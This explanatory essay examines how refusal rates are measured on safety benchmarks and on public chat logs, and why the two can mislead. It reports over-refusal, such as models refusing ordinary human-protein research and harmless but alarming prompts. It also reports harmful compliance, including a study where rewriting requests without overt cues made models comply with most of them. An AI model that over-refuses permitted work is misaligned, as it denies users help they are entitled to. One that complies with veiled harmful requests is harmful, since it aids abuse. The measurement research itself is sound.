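# Refusal Rates on Real User Requests and on Benchmark Prompts

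## What a refusal rate measures and where the prompts come from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decline some requests. Developers train them to decline requests involving matters such as fraud, weapons or abuse, but the models also decline some harmless ones. The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that a model declines. Researchers often measure it on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of requests used to test different models, and treat the result as evidence of how safe a model is. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) examined the 29 releases behind the 50 best-ranked chat models of July 2024 and found that developers had reported at least one quantitative safety test for 16 of the releases. For 11 of those 16, the developers relied at least partly on private test data.

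Benchmark prompts can look very unlike what people type to a chatbot. To give two invented examples, a benchmark might contain the line "Give instructions for secretly tracking a partner's phone without getting caught," while a chatbot user might write, "ok so me and my bf have been together 4 yrs and hes always late now, says its work, maybe it is idk. he has an old samsung and i know the pin. is there an app that shows where he is but doesnt put an icon on the screen? not trying to be crazy lol". Both are requests for the same help, but the benchmark line states the bad purpose openly, while the chat message reveals it only in the request for an app with no icon. A model that declines the first may well answer the second. A model that refuses more readily may decline both, but also decline someone who wants to find their own lost Samsung.

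People disagree about what a model's refusal rate on benchmark prompts shows about how it responds to real user requests. Some think benchmark rates make deployed models look safer than they are, while others think they make them look worse. A third view is that nobody can tell without replaying real conversations to the model and reading its responses.

### What counts as a refusal

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of requests that a developer might want a model to decline, classifies every answer as either a fulfilment or a refusal. An answer is a fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, and a refusal otherwise, regardless of its opening words. If a model apologises, warns that the plan is unethical and then supplies the instructions, it has fulfilled the request. An answer that begins with "Sure" but supplies nothing usable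 is a refusal. A partial refusal, in which a model answers only part of a request or hedges its help with warnings, is therefore classified by how much help it gives.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks on models and defences against them, uses a different definition. It counts an answer against the model if the answer is a clear attempt at the harmful task, even a failed one. For example, a script for secretly recording someone's keystrokes counts even if the code is wrong. The aim was to separate a model's willingness from its skill. An inept answer that helps nobody could therefore count as a refusal under the first definition and as a safety failure under the second, so two published rates may differ even if the models behave the same way.

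Studies usually apply the definition to thousands of responses using a judge, a model or classifier that labels each one. Judges disagree on some borderline responses. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, found that two judges gave the same label to 89% of first responses in public chat logs.

Chance also affects whether a model refuses. A chatbot normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same model may decline one message and answer a near-identical one. Kireyev's method depends on finding such pairs. Mazeika and colleagues remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, so each prompt gets one fixed answer. A prompt that the model would normally decline nine times in ten then counts as a refusal, the same as one it would always decline.

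Whether a model was right to decline a request depends on the policy, meaning the developer's rules about what the model may help with. Harmful compliance is giving help that the policy says to refuse, and over-refusal is declining a request that the policy allows. Xie and colleagues included requests for legal advice because some developers might consider such advice too risky and others might not. They tested more than 50 models and found that one, Gemini-1.5-flash, consistently refused these requests, while most of the others answered. Its refusals would be correct under a policy that forbids legal advice, but would count as over-refusal under one that permits it.

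### Prompts written for tests

A benchmark prompt is a request from a fixed test set, written or selected by researchers or generated by a model. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Seventy were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 datasets released from 2023 onward, 21 consisted entirely of text from a language model, most often some version of GPT-3.5. Very few datasets contained what people had typed to a chatbot in ordinary use. In 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024, some or all of the entries came from older datasets, so one group's phrasing can turn up in another group's test years later.

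AdvBench is an early and influential example. Zou, Wang and colleagues published it in 2023 with their work on automated attacks, which search for strings of text that make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Xie and colleagues point out that all its harmful prompts are imperatives, such as "Write a tutorial". Mazeika and colleagues later modelled the simplest part of HarmBench, 200 short self-contained requests, on AdvBench and on the dataset of a 2023 competition in attacking models.

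HarmBench has 510 requests. To decide what to include, its authors had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them then wrote requests by hand that they judged would break the law or widely held norms. Besides the 200 short requests, 100 seek copyrighted text, 110 come with an image and 100 come with a passage of context, such as the profile of a voter whom the model is to mislead by email. The context makes these last requests more specific and harder to satisfy with a search engine, which the authors had found was too easy to do with AdvBench's requests.

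HarmBench also went through several passes to remove or alter requests with a plausible innocent purpose. The authors give the example of encryption code, which a criminal could put into ransomware but which developers of security software also need. This is sensible for a test of refusal, since a model should not lose marks for helping a security engineer. But for one such request, about altering viruses, the authors think students and researchers probably far outnumber people with bad intentions. Ambiguous requests like these are a large part of what a deployed model has to judge, and HarmBench deliberately leaves most of them out.

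Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench partly to correct the mix of topics in earlier datasets. They merged the categories of ten such datasets and had GPT-4 assign the old prompts to them. Four authors then reviewed the prompts that did not fit, adding and splitting categories until they agreed on 44. The old prompts covered these categories unevenly, with self-harm about a third as common as fraud or sexual content. The team therefore included ten requests per category, 440 in total, and wrote many new ones to fill the gaps. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to an earlier prompt. They phrased every base request as an imperative and then made 20 altered versions of each, including questions, slang, misspellings, translations and ciphers, for another 8,800 prompts.

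Having equal numbers of prompts in each category helps find a model's weak spots. It also gives crimes against animals the same weight as fraud in the overall refusal rate, and there is no reason to expect any population of users to send requests in those proportions.

### Prompts taken from chat logs

A natural request is a logged message that a person typed to a chatbot for their own purposes. The fullest record of such messages is production traffic, the private conversations users have with a company's released product. Outsiders cannot see this traffic, so they work with two public collections.

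*WildChat* (2024) describes a corpus of one million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns. The researchers offered free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. In return, users explicitly consented, in two steps, to the collection and release of their anonymised transcripts. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini.

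That later release exists in two versions, so a refusal rate on "WildChat" is ambiguous unless the version is named. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,743,336 conversations in the full version, which has controlled access. The freely available version omits conversations that a moderation filter flagged. Figures in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, imply that it holds about 3.2 million conversations, so roughly a third are missing. Kireyev used the full version because the flagged conversations contain most of the cases in which a model might either refuse or comply. The filtering is also incomplete, since Deshmukh and colleagues found many erotic prompts in the part labelled non-toxic.

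The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations gathered between April and August 2023 on the researchers' own website, where anyone could talk to 25 models without paying or registering. Users consented through the site's terms of use, a lighter procedure than WildChat's. The researchers tried to remove conversations with personal information but deliberately kept the unsafe ones. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5%. The researchers expect the true share to be higher because their own reading turned up many harmful messages that the tool had missed.

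Nearly half of these conversations (490,712) were with Vicuna-13B, which had no training specifically for safety. GPT-4 accounts for 7,304 and Claude-2 for 2,241. A refusal rate computed from the recorded answers would therefore mostly describe an open model from 2023. The prompts are less dated than the answers, and Zheng and colleagues suggest sending them to other models to get new answers.

According to Zheng and colleagues, most visitors to the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, so the people who typed those prompts are not a representative sample of chatbot users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) goes further and treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models and enter adversarial and explicit prompts early. Some groups of near-identical prompts look as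 if scripts generated them. Part of this log therefore consists of amateur tests, and its natural requests differ less from benchmark prompts than the two names suggest.

WildChat is skewed in a different way. *WildChat* warns that hosting the service on Hugging Face attracts people in IT, that links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and that anonymity may attract conversations people would avoid on a site with accounts. A few heavy users also skew the log. Deshmukh and colleagues found 275,635 requests for stories from 14,404 hashed internet addresses (scrambled codes that replace the real ones). The median address sent two, and the mean was 19. Of these requests, 43.5% were sexually explicit or similar, compared with 8.5% for WildChat overall, so the habits of a small group can change the refusal rate for the whole log. Correcting for this is hard because one person may appear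 under several addresses, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier.

The age and length of conversations also matter. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) could compare the original WildChat with OpenAI's production traffic. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old. About two thirds of those sampled had at most two user turns, and in 3% the user had only said hello. Few involved long tasks in which a model used tools. Newer data can have other problems. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excludes all WildChat-4.8M data from September 2024 onward because of huge spikes in activity, much of which did not look like conversation.

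### How the rates fit together

Suppose that every request is either harmful under the policy or allowed by it, and that every answer is either a refusal or compliance. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests with which the model complies, and b the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

overall refusal rate = π(1 − c) + (1 − π)b

harmful compliance per 100,000 requests = 100,000 · π · c

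The first term of the overall rate covers refusals that follow the policy, and the second covers over-refusals. On a benchmark of only harmful requests, π is 1, so the second term is zero and the refusal rate is 1 − c for those requests. On a list of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, π is 0 and the rate is b. A chat log contains both harmful and harmless requests, in a proportion that is unknown until someone labels them.

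The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the quantities move.

| Case | π | c | b | Overall refusal rate | Harmful compliance per 100,000 | Over-refusals per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 1.48% | 20 | 495 |
| More compliance with harmful requests | 1% | 15% | 0.5% | 1.35% | 150 | 495 |
| The same, with more over-refusal | 1% | 15% | 0.63% | 1.47% | 150 | 624 |
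| Starting model, more harmful requests | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.45% | 40 | 490 |

Between the first two rows, harmful compliance rises more than sevenfold, from 20 to 150 per 100,000, while the overall refusal rate falls from about 1.48% to 1.35%. Someone tracking only the overall rate could mistake that drop for noise, or even for a welcome reduction in over-refusal. The overall rate changes little because harmful requests are rare here. With π at 1%, even complying with every harmful request would lower it by less than one percentage point from its starting value.

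In the third row, the model helps with more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones. These changes nearly cancel, so the total refusal rate is about the same as at the start. The fourth row shows the original model with users who send more harmful requests. Its refusal rate rises by about two thirds, and its harmful compliance doubles.

A total refusal rate therefore cannot measure safety, whether it comes from a public log or a company's own traffic. Estimating harm from refusals requires c, measured on harmful requests like those users really send, and π, which depends on who the users are.

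## The view that benchmarks make models look safer than they are

Many chat models refuse almost every request on AdvBench. Critics of such tests think the prompts are too easy to refuse because so many contain an overt cue, a word or phrase that makes harmful intent obvious, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". Developers train models to refuse requests with such cues, so people who mean harm have good reason to leave them out. A model could therefore score very well on the benchmark and still help most of the people its developers worry about.

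An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a program refused every message containing one of a few dozen words, such as "hack", "bomb" and "illegal", and passed everything else to a model that never refuses. It would probably refuse a large part of AdvBench. It would also answer the message in the previous section about secretly tracking a boyfriend's phone, which contains none of those words. No current chatbot is that crude, but a high refusal rate on AdvBench does not show how far a model differs from the filter. (A model may also recognise a blunt prompt as a test and refuse for that reason, which is a separate problem.)

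The benchmark measures c, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, for openly worded requests. On this view, c is much higher for the harmful requests that people really send.

### The wording of AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026) give the most detailed version of the argument in *Intent Laundering*. They audited AdvBench and the 200 short requests in HarmBench because researchers rely on them heavily. More than 5,700 papers cite the pair or one of their main offshoots, such as SORRY-Bench.

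They began by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. After pooling the two datasets and removing filler words and stock instructions such as "write", they plotted the 40 most frequent single words, pairs and triples. Words such as "steal" were unusually common, and the longer runs were more explicit, with phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "commit identity theft". Some cues consist entirely of innocent words, such as "without", "getting" and "caught", which together indicate that the user expects to do something wrong.

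This is good evidence that the prompts make their intent obvious, but the plots show only which phrases are most common, not what share of prompts contain one. The authors decided for themselves what counted as a cue, and they included "tutorial" and "step-by-step", which also appear in harmless requests. Their claim that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely use such language rests on earlier writing about security and deception. They did not compare the benchmarks with a log of real harmful requests, so the paper does not show how people word sensitive requests.

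### Near-duplicates and the effective sample

Golchin and Wetter also found that many prompts in AdvBench repeat one another. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and computed the similarity of every pair. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. They called a prompt unique at a given threshold if its similarity to every other prompt in the dataset was below that threshold.

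Over 11% of AdvBench's 520 prompts have a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.99, and over 45% have one at 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% of a sample of 520 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. HarmBench has much less duplication than AdvBench. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts are duplicated, compared with 3.5% of an equally large sample of the mathematics problems.

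The comparison with mathematics is a little unfair to AdvBench, because its prompts are short commands that often open the same way, while a school problem usually has its own names, objects and quantities. Some of the similarity at 0.85 may therefore come from sentence form. The authors knew of this risk and chose an embedding model they expected to reduce it. Sentence form is a less convincing explanation for the matches at 0.95 and 0.99.

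Duplicates matter because a second copy of a question adds little information. If a model refuses one request to break into a government database, it will probably refuse the same request with two words changed. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. For n prompts in equal groups of m near-copies, it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how closely a model's results agree within a group. If the copies behave independently, ρ is 0 and all n prompts count. If they always get the same result, ρ is 1 and only the number of groups counts. Golchin and Wetter grouped AdvBench at a threshold of 0.9 and were left with 207 distinct requests. If each group behaves as one request, a measured refusal rate of 96% has a margin of error of at least 2.7 percentage points, instead of the 1.7 points that 520 independent prompts would give.

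Repetition can also shift the score. In a test of 100 prompts, 60 might be versions of one request and the other 40 all different. A model that refuses the repeated request and 30 of the others scores 90%, but only 76% (31 of 41) if each distinct request is counted once. If it complied with the repeated request instead, it would score 30% on the full list and 73% on the distinct requests. Duplicates therefore make a model look safer only if it refuses the repeated requests more often than the rest.

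The audit's results suggest that duplication is not the main reason for high scores on AdvBench. When Golchin and Wetter tested their models on the 207 distinct requests in their original wording, the models complied with only about 4% on average. The argument that AdvBench makes models look safer than they are therefore depends mostly on the cues.

### How much the words themselves matter

Training experiments suggest one way a model might learn to react to phrases. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four small open models on the same 256 safety examples but varied the answers, which either opened with a stock apology before explaining the problem with the request or gave only the explanation. Both versions of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 2% of AdvBench prompts. But the version trained with apologies declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, and it answered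 39% of harmless prompts that merely sound alarming, compared with 71% for the other version.

This supports the critics in one respect, since the two versions of the model scored the same on AdvBench but differed greatly in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. But the apology-trained version's mistakes were refusals of harmless requests. The critics also need to show that reliance on words makes models miss harmful requests, and Kim and Kim found little difference between the versions in that respect. On four harder benchmarks, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, they complied with 21% and 20% of requests on average.

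*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested how eight open models responded when the wording of harmful requests changed but the models did not. Appending an unrelated alarming word to requests that all eight had answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points. For requests that a model had refused, replacing the single word that most influenced the refusal with a milder synonym lowered refusal rates by 8 to 23 points. Deleting a phrase such as "without getting caught" lowered them by 17 to 36 points, although this test used only 23 prompts and the deletion changes what the user is asking for.

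These are large effects for such small edits, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety tests should control their vocabulary. Yet most of the refusals remained after one alarming word was replaced. The substitutions also raised the harmfulness of the answers by only 0.04 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. One reason could be that the study counted any answer containing a statement of refusal as a refusal, whatever else it contained, so the refusal rate could fall without an equal rise in harmful help.

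Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found even less dependence on cues. Small open models refused AdvBench requests about equally often whether or not the requests contained trigger words. A plain description of a crime may be enough to prompt a refusal. All three studies used open models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial models, which may respond differently.

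### The audit's result on rewritten prompts

Golchin and Wetter's main experiment made a much larger change. When a language model rewrote AdvBench's prompts without overt cues, average compliance across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, rose from a few percent of prompts to a large majority. Compliance rose similarly on HarmBench and on a third dataset that Golchin and Wetter had not used to develop their method.

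Taken at face value, this means most refusals on these benchmarks depend on how the request sounds, which is a far stronger conclusion than the single-word experiments support. The results may differ partly because cues add up, so removing all of them has a much larger effect than removing one. But the rewriting also changed other things, which may also explain some of the difference.

Some rewrites changed a request's setting as well as its vocabulary. This can change what the user is asking for, and a developer's policy might reasonably treat the new request differently. To guard against this, the study counted an answer as harmful compliance only if it served the original purpose and its details would be usable in reality. Still, the study reports a single result for the combined change, which doesn't show how much compliance would have risen if every request had kept its original setting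 and lost only its cues.

GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers, so if it misclassified a rewrite as preserving the original aim, it might repeat the mistake when grading. In a check of 100 answers, its labels matched the majority view of three human experts 90% of the time for safety and 94% for practical usefulness. The experts agreed with one another only 82% and 77% of the time, respectively, which suggests that many of the answers were hard to classify.

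A different judge might have given different numbers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit, used judges from two model families and found that their measurements of over-refusal had a correlation of 0.990, but their measurements of harmful compliance on borderline answers had a correlation of only 0.356. The exact size of the rise is therefore uncertain, but grading errors as large as those found in the human check could not explain a rise from a few percent to a large majority.

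It is less clear how well the result applies to chatbot users, because a model wrote the new prompts and they may not resemble anything a person would type. Both authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. They work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers and could benefit if those developers lose confidence in free public benchmarks. They did publish their prompts and settings, so other researchers can repeat the work.

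### Less explicit prompts and newer models

Golchin and Wetter suspect that developers' private tests rely on the same cues as the public ones. Their evidence is indirect. These models also score as reasonably safe on the private tests, and the rewritten prompts worked on models from every developer Golchin and Wetter tested.

Anthropic tested something close to this in February 2026 and got a very different result. Its safety report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the company's usual single-message tests as nearly saturated, meaning recent models score so close to 100% that the tests barely distinguish them. Anthropic therefore had a model generate a harder set, with 5,000 harmful requests in each of 14 policy areas, and made their intent less explicit.

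The overall share of harmless responses from Opus 4.6 fell only from 99.64% on the original set to 99.18% on the harder one. Even this small drop may come from a difference in languages, because the first figure covers seven languages and the second only English. The English results are more comparable, although the original set also included a category on explosives that the harder one lacked.

| Model | Harmless responses, original prompts | Harmless responses, less explicit prompts |
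|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% |

If these models were mainly recognising phrases, their scores should have dropped sharply. The new wording did expose a weakness with harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of them when Anthropic added elaborate justifications, compared with 0.04% of the original English requests. A saturated test can therefore hide a real failing, in this case too much caution.

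Several differences could explain why Anthropic's result conflicts with the audit. All four models are newer than the two Claude models that Golchin and Wetter tested, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and may be better at judging requests. Anthropic's rewriting may also have disguised the requests less. In the example it published, the new version drops the open admission of purpose but still describes a recognisably abusive plan. Anthropic was also testing its own products, with its own prompts and grading. Running the audit's prompts on the newer models, with an independent judge, would help separate these explanations.

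Later Claude models do not show steady improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept its high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, but that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to them somewhat more often than other recent models.

Independent evidence on fairly recent models is less reassuring than Anthropic's test. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 sets of prompts. Each set presented the same task with a harmless, an ambiguous and an openly malicious purpose, and the ambiguous request was worded in five ways. On average, the models answered all five wordings safely in only 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, their safety changed with the wording.

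These results fit the critics' view that models do worse when users don't state a bad purpose, but they do not show that models fail to identify the danger. When Uppaal and colleagues showed models the ambiguous prompts they had answered unsafely and asked how to respond, some models, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal. They had identified the risk and still given too much detail. The prompts are also synthetic, and someone with an innocent purpose could have sent any of the ambiguous ones. A policy might allow substantial help with them, so an unsafe answer here is a different kind of failure from carrying out an openly criminal request.

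### Attackers and ordinary users

Golchin and Wetter judge the benchmarks by how closely their prompts resemble deliberate attacks, which they say hide their purpose, are carefully designed to get past safeguards, and differ from everyday messages. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to compare attack methods, which disguise its plain prompts, so the plain prompts were never meant to resemble attacks on their own. The criticism is fairer when a developer cites the refusal rate on the plain prompts as evidence that a model is safe to release.

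Deliberate attackers are also only some of the people who send harmful requests. They can plan their wording and try again if it fails. Someone who is angry, drunk or merely curious may type exactly what they want, overt cues included. If s is the share of harmful requests that state their purpose openly, then

c = s · c(open) + (1 − s) · c(veiled)

where c(open) and c(veiled) are the rates of compliance with open and veiled requests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model complies with 4% of open requests and 60% of veiled ones. If nine in ten harmful requests are open, it complies with 9.6% of them overall. If only half are open, it complies with 32%. A benchmark of open requests would report 4% in both cases, so it would make the model look safer than it is, but by how much depends on s. The audit contains no estimate of s, because Golchin and Wetter studied test prompts and rewritten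 versions of them, not messages from users.

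## The view that benchmarks make models look worse than they are

Some people argue that benchmark scores exaggerate how often models give harmful help and how often they refuse harmless requests. In ordinary use, they say, a model seldom does either. The makers of many newer test sets chose prompts that models had handled badly, and the best-known tests of over-refusal consist of harmless prompts designed to provoke a refusal. Critics of AdvBench see the opposite bias in it, because they think its prompts are too easy to refuse.

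### Test sets built from earlier failures

OpenAI's safety tests have moved in this direction as its models improved. The *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report published with the o1 model, describes a test set built with OpenAI's moderation tool. For each category of harm, the set contained the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest. This method selects messages that look harmful, whether or not a model had answered them badly. By the time GPT-5 was released, recent models were close to perfect on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI judged in the GPT-5 system card that those tests no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety, and it turned to a harder set called the Production Benchmarks.

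OpenAI now reports these results under the heading "Challenging Prompts". In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues define these prompts as production prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it built the tests around cases where its models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It repeats the warning in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

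Suppose users send 100,000 harmful requests and a model complies with 2,000 of them, or 2%. The developer makes those 2,000 requests into a test. A new model that complies with 500 of them fails the test 25% of the time, although those failures amount to only 0.5% of all the harmful requests. The test also misses any failures on the 98,000 requests that the old model refused. If the new model complies with 980 of those, its true failure rate is 1.48%, and the test includes only about a third of its failures.

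Prompt selection can also make older models look worse than newer ones. For one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had other models write prompts intended to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these prompts than Astra did. OpenAI says that it expected this because the prompts targeted earlier models, and that the older models' scores do not represent their performance on real traffic. Astra may well be more robust, but some of its lead probably comes from how OpenAI made the prompts.

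Grading mistakes also matter more on a set selected for bad answers, because a developer who collects the answers that a judge marked as bad also collects harmless answers that the judge misread. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for hateful content, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, and its policy allows such translations.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

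OpenAI has published figures for GPT-5.5 on both hard and ordinary prompts. The model broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of cases on the Challenging Prompts. OpenAI also had it write new final answers to recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break the same policy. The rate on the Challenging Prompts was more than 300 times as high.

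This gap is less reassuring than it looks, because the two percentages have different denominators. The 17.8% is a share of difficult conversations chosen for the harassment test, while the 0.056% is a share of all turns, including requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets. If p is the share of turns in which someone seeks harassing content that the policy forbids, and every violation comes from such a turn, then

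compliance with those requests = 0.056% / p

If 1% of turns contain a harassment request, the model complies with 5.6% of those requests. If 0.1% do, it complies with 56%. The model does better on real harassment requests than on the hard set only if more than about 0.31% of turns contain one. Harassing answers are rare in ChatGPT, which could be because the model refuses well or because few people ask for them.

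OpenAI also says its method for estimating the lower figure is experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The next section covers how well either kind of test predicts what happens after release.

### Filters and instructions around the model

A chatbot usually includes more than the model itself. The company may run classifiers, smaller programs that check requests or answers and block some of them. It may also add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI runs its Challenging Prompts without its system-level safeguards, to check that the model itself behaves acceptably. It therefore expects the real rate of violations to be even lower than its estimate from ordinary traffic.

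Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gives an example of the difference. The company found that the new model had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. It says that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, largely fixed the problem. A test of the model without that prompt would still show the weakness, and so might another company's product that gives the model different instructions.

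But filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic set the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 cautiously because of the model's skill at hacking, and wrote in September 2026 that they would continue to block some benign or borderline uses. They made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

Both effects fit into the quantities from the first section, where c is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with and b the share of harmless ones it refuses. Suppose a filter blocks a share f of the model's harmful answers and a share g of the harmless requests that the model would have answered. For the whole product, the rates become

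harmful compliance = c(1 − f)

over-refusal = b + (1 − b)g

In an invented example, a model complies with 15% of harmful requests and refuses 0.5% of harmless ones, and 1% of users' requests are harmful. Adding a filter that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would cut harmful compliance from 150 to 30 per 100,000 requests but raise over-refusals from 495 to about 1,480. Testing the model without the filter would overstate the product's harmful compliance fivefold and miss two thirds of its over-refusals. Leaving out the filter therefore makes the product look worse on harmful requests, as this view holds, but better on harmless ones.

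### Harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals

Two tests of over-refusal appear often in the research. Paul Röttger and others wrote the older one, XSTest, by hand in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, all of which look harmful. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and another asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. The audit *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* quotes a Llama 2 model that declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process". Newer models seldom make that mistake. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of XSTest properly.

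Cui and colleagues wanted a larger and harder test. They explain that randomly sampling natural prompts from standard datasets gives very few refusals, so they tried to create prompts that models would refuse by mistake. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then turn each request into five harmless ones. A request about killing someone might become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They told the model to make the harmless prompts likely to trigger a refusal and to avoid words such as "safe" and "legal", which would have made them too obviously innocent.

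Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe. If they rejected one, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt could still qualify if the three models judged the answer harmless. This left 80,000 prompts. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of them and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Because newer models refused far fewer, Cui and colleagues also made a subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. A high refusal rate on that subset is partly due to how they chose it.

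Some of those refusals may be correct. Compared with expert labels, the voting models passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts had been harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of the final prompts would be harmful, and they put the actual starting share lower. Even so, 1.8% of 80,000 is over 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Mislabelled prompts could be concentrated in that subset, because it was chosen from prompts that several models refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than harmless ones.

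*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* ran open models on both tests and on BOLD, a set of prompts from Wikipedia about demographic groups that were not designed to provoke refusals. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that four of the models refused.

| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 1.56% | 0.62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 4.22% | 2.80% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62% | 11.11% | 1.91% |
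| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.06% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused 26 times as large a share of OR-Bench as of XSTest. It looks far more cautious than Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench but less cautious on XSTest. Teuken, a European model, refused a larger share of XSTest than of OR-Bench, so neither test is simply a harder version of the other. All three models refused a smaller share of BOLD, as this view would predict. But Llama-2-7B refused 8.87% of BOLD, nearly as large a share as it refused of the two provocative sets, so a model can also over-refuse prompts that weren't chosen to provoke refusals.

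The choice of models and prompts also affects broader conclusions. On their hard subset, Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. The audit, which used 21 open models and the full set of prompts, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The audit's result gives no reason to believe that a safer model has to refuse more harmless requests, though the first result alone might suggest it.

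### Nineteen models on the same biology prompts

Researchers can find high over-refusal without selecting prompts that models refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks, using targets from public databases. Its 141 prompts came in sets of three, and each set applied the same kind of task to an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, and one from a tightly controlled organism or a toxin. For example, one set asked for a molecule that binds to a human receptor, another that binds to a tuberculosis protein, and a third that binds to a bacterial toxin. Weidener and colleagues fixed the prompts before testing any model, so they could not have picked the ones that drew refusals.

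Every model got each prompt five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Partial answers did not count as refusals.

| Model | Human protein | Dangerous organism | Controlled organism or toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
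| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The first column is the clearest evidence of over-refusal, because those prompts ask for ordinary research on human proteins and carry no biosecurity warning. Three models refused more than half of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of them as Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt in the last column. Llama 3.3 70B almost never refused, even when a separate set of 15 prompts asked for openly harmful work. It refused those once in 75 attempts.

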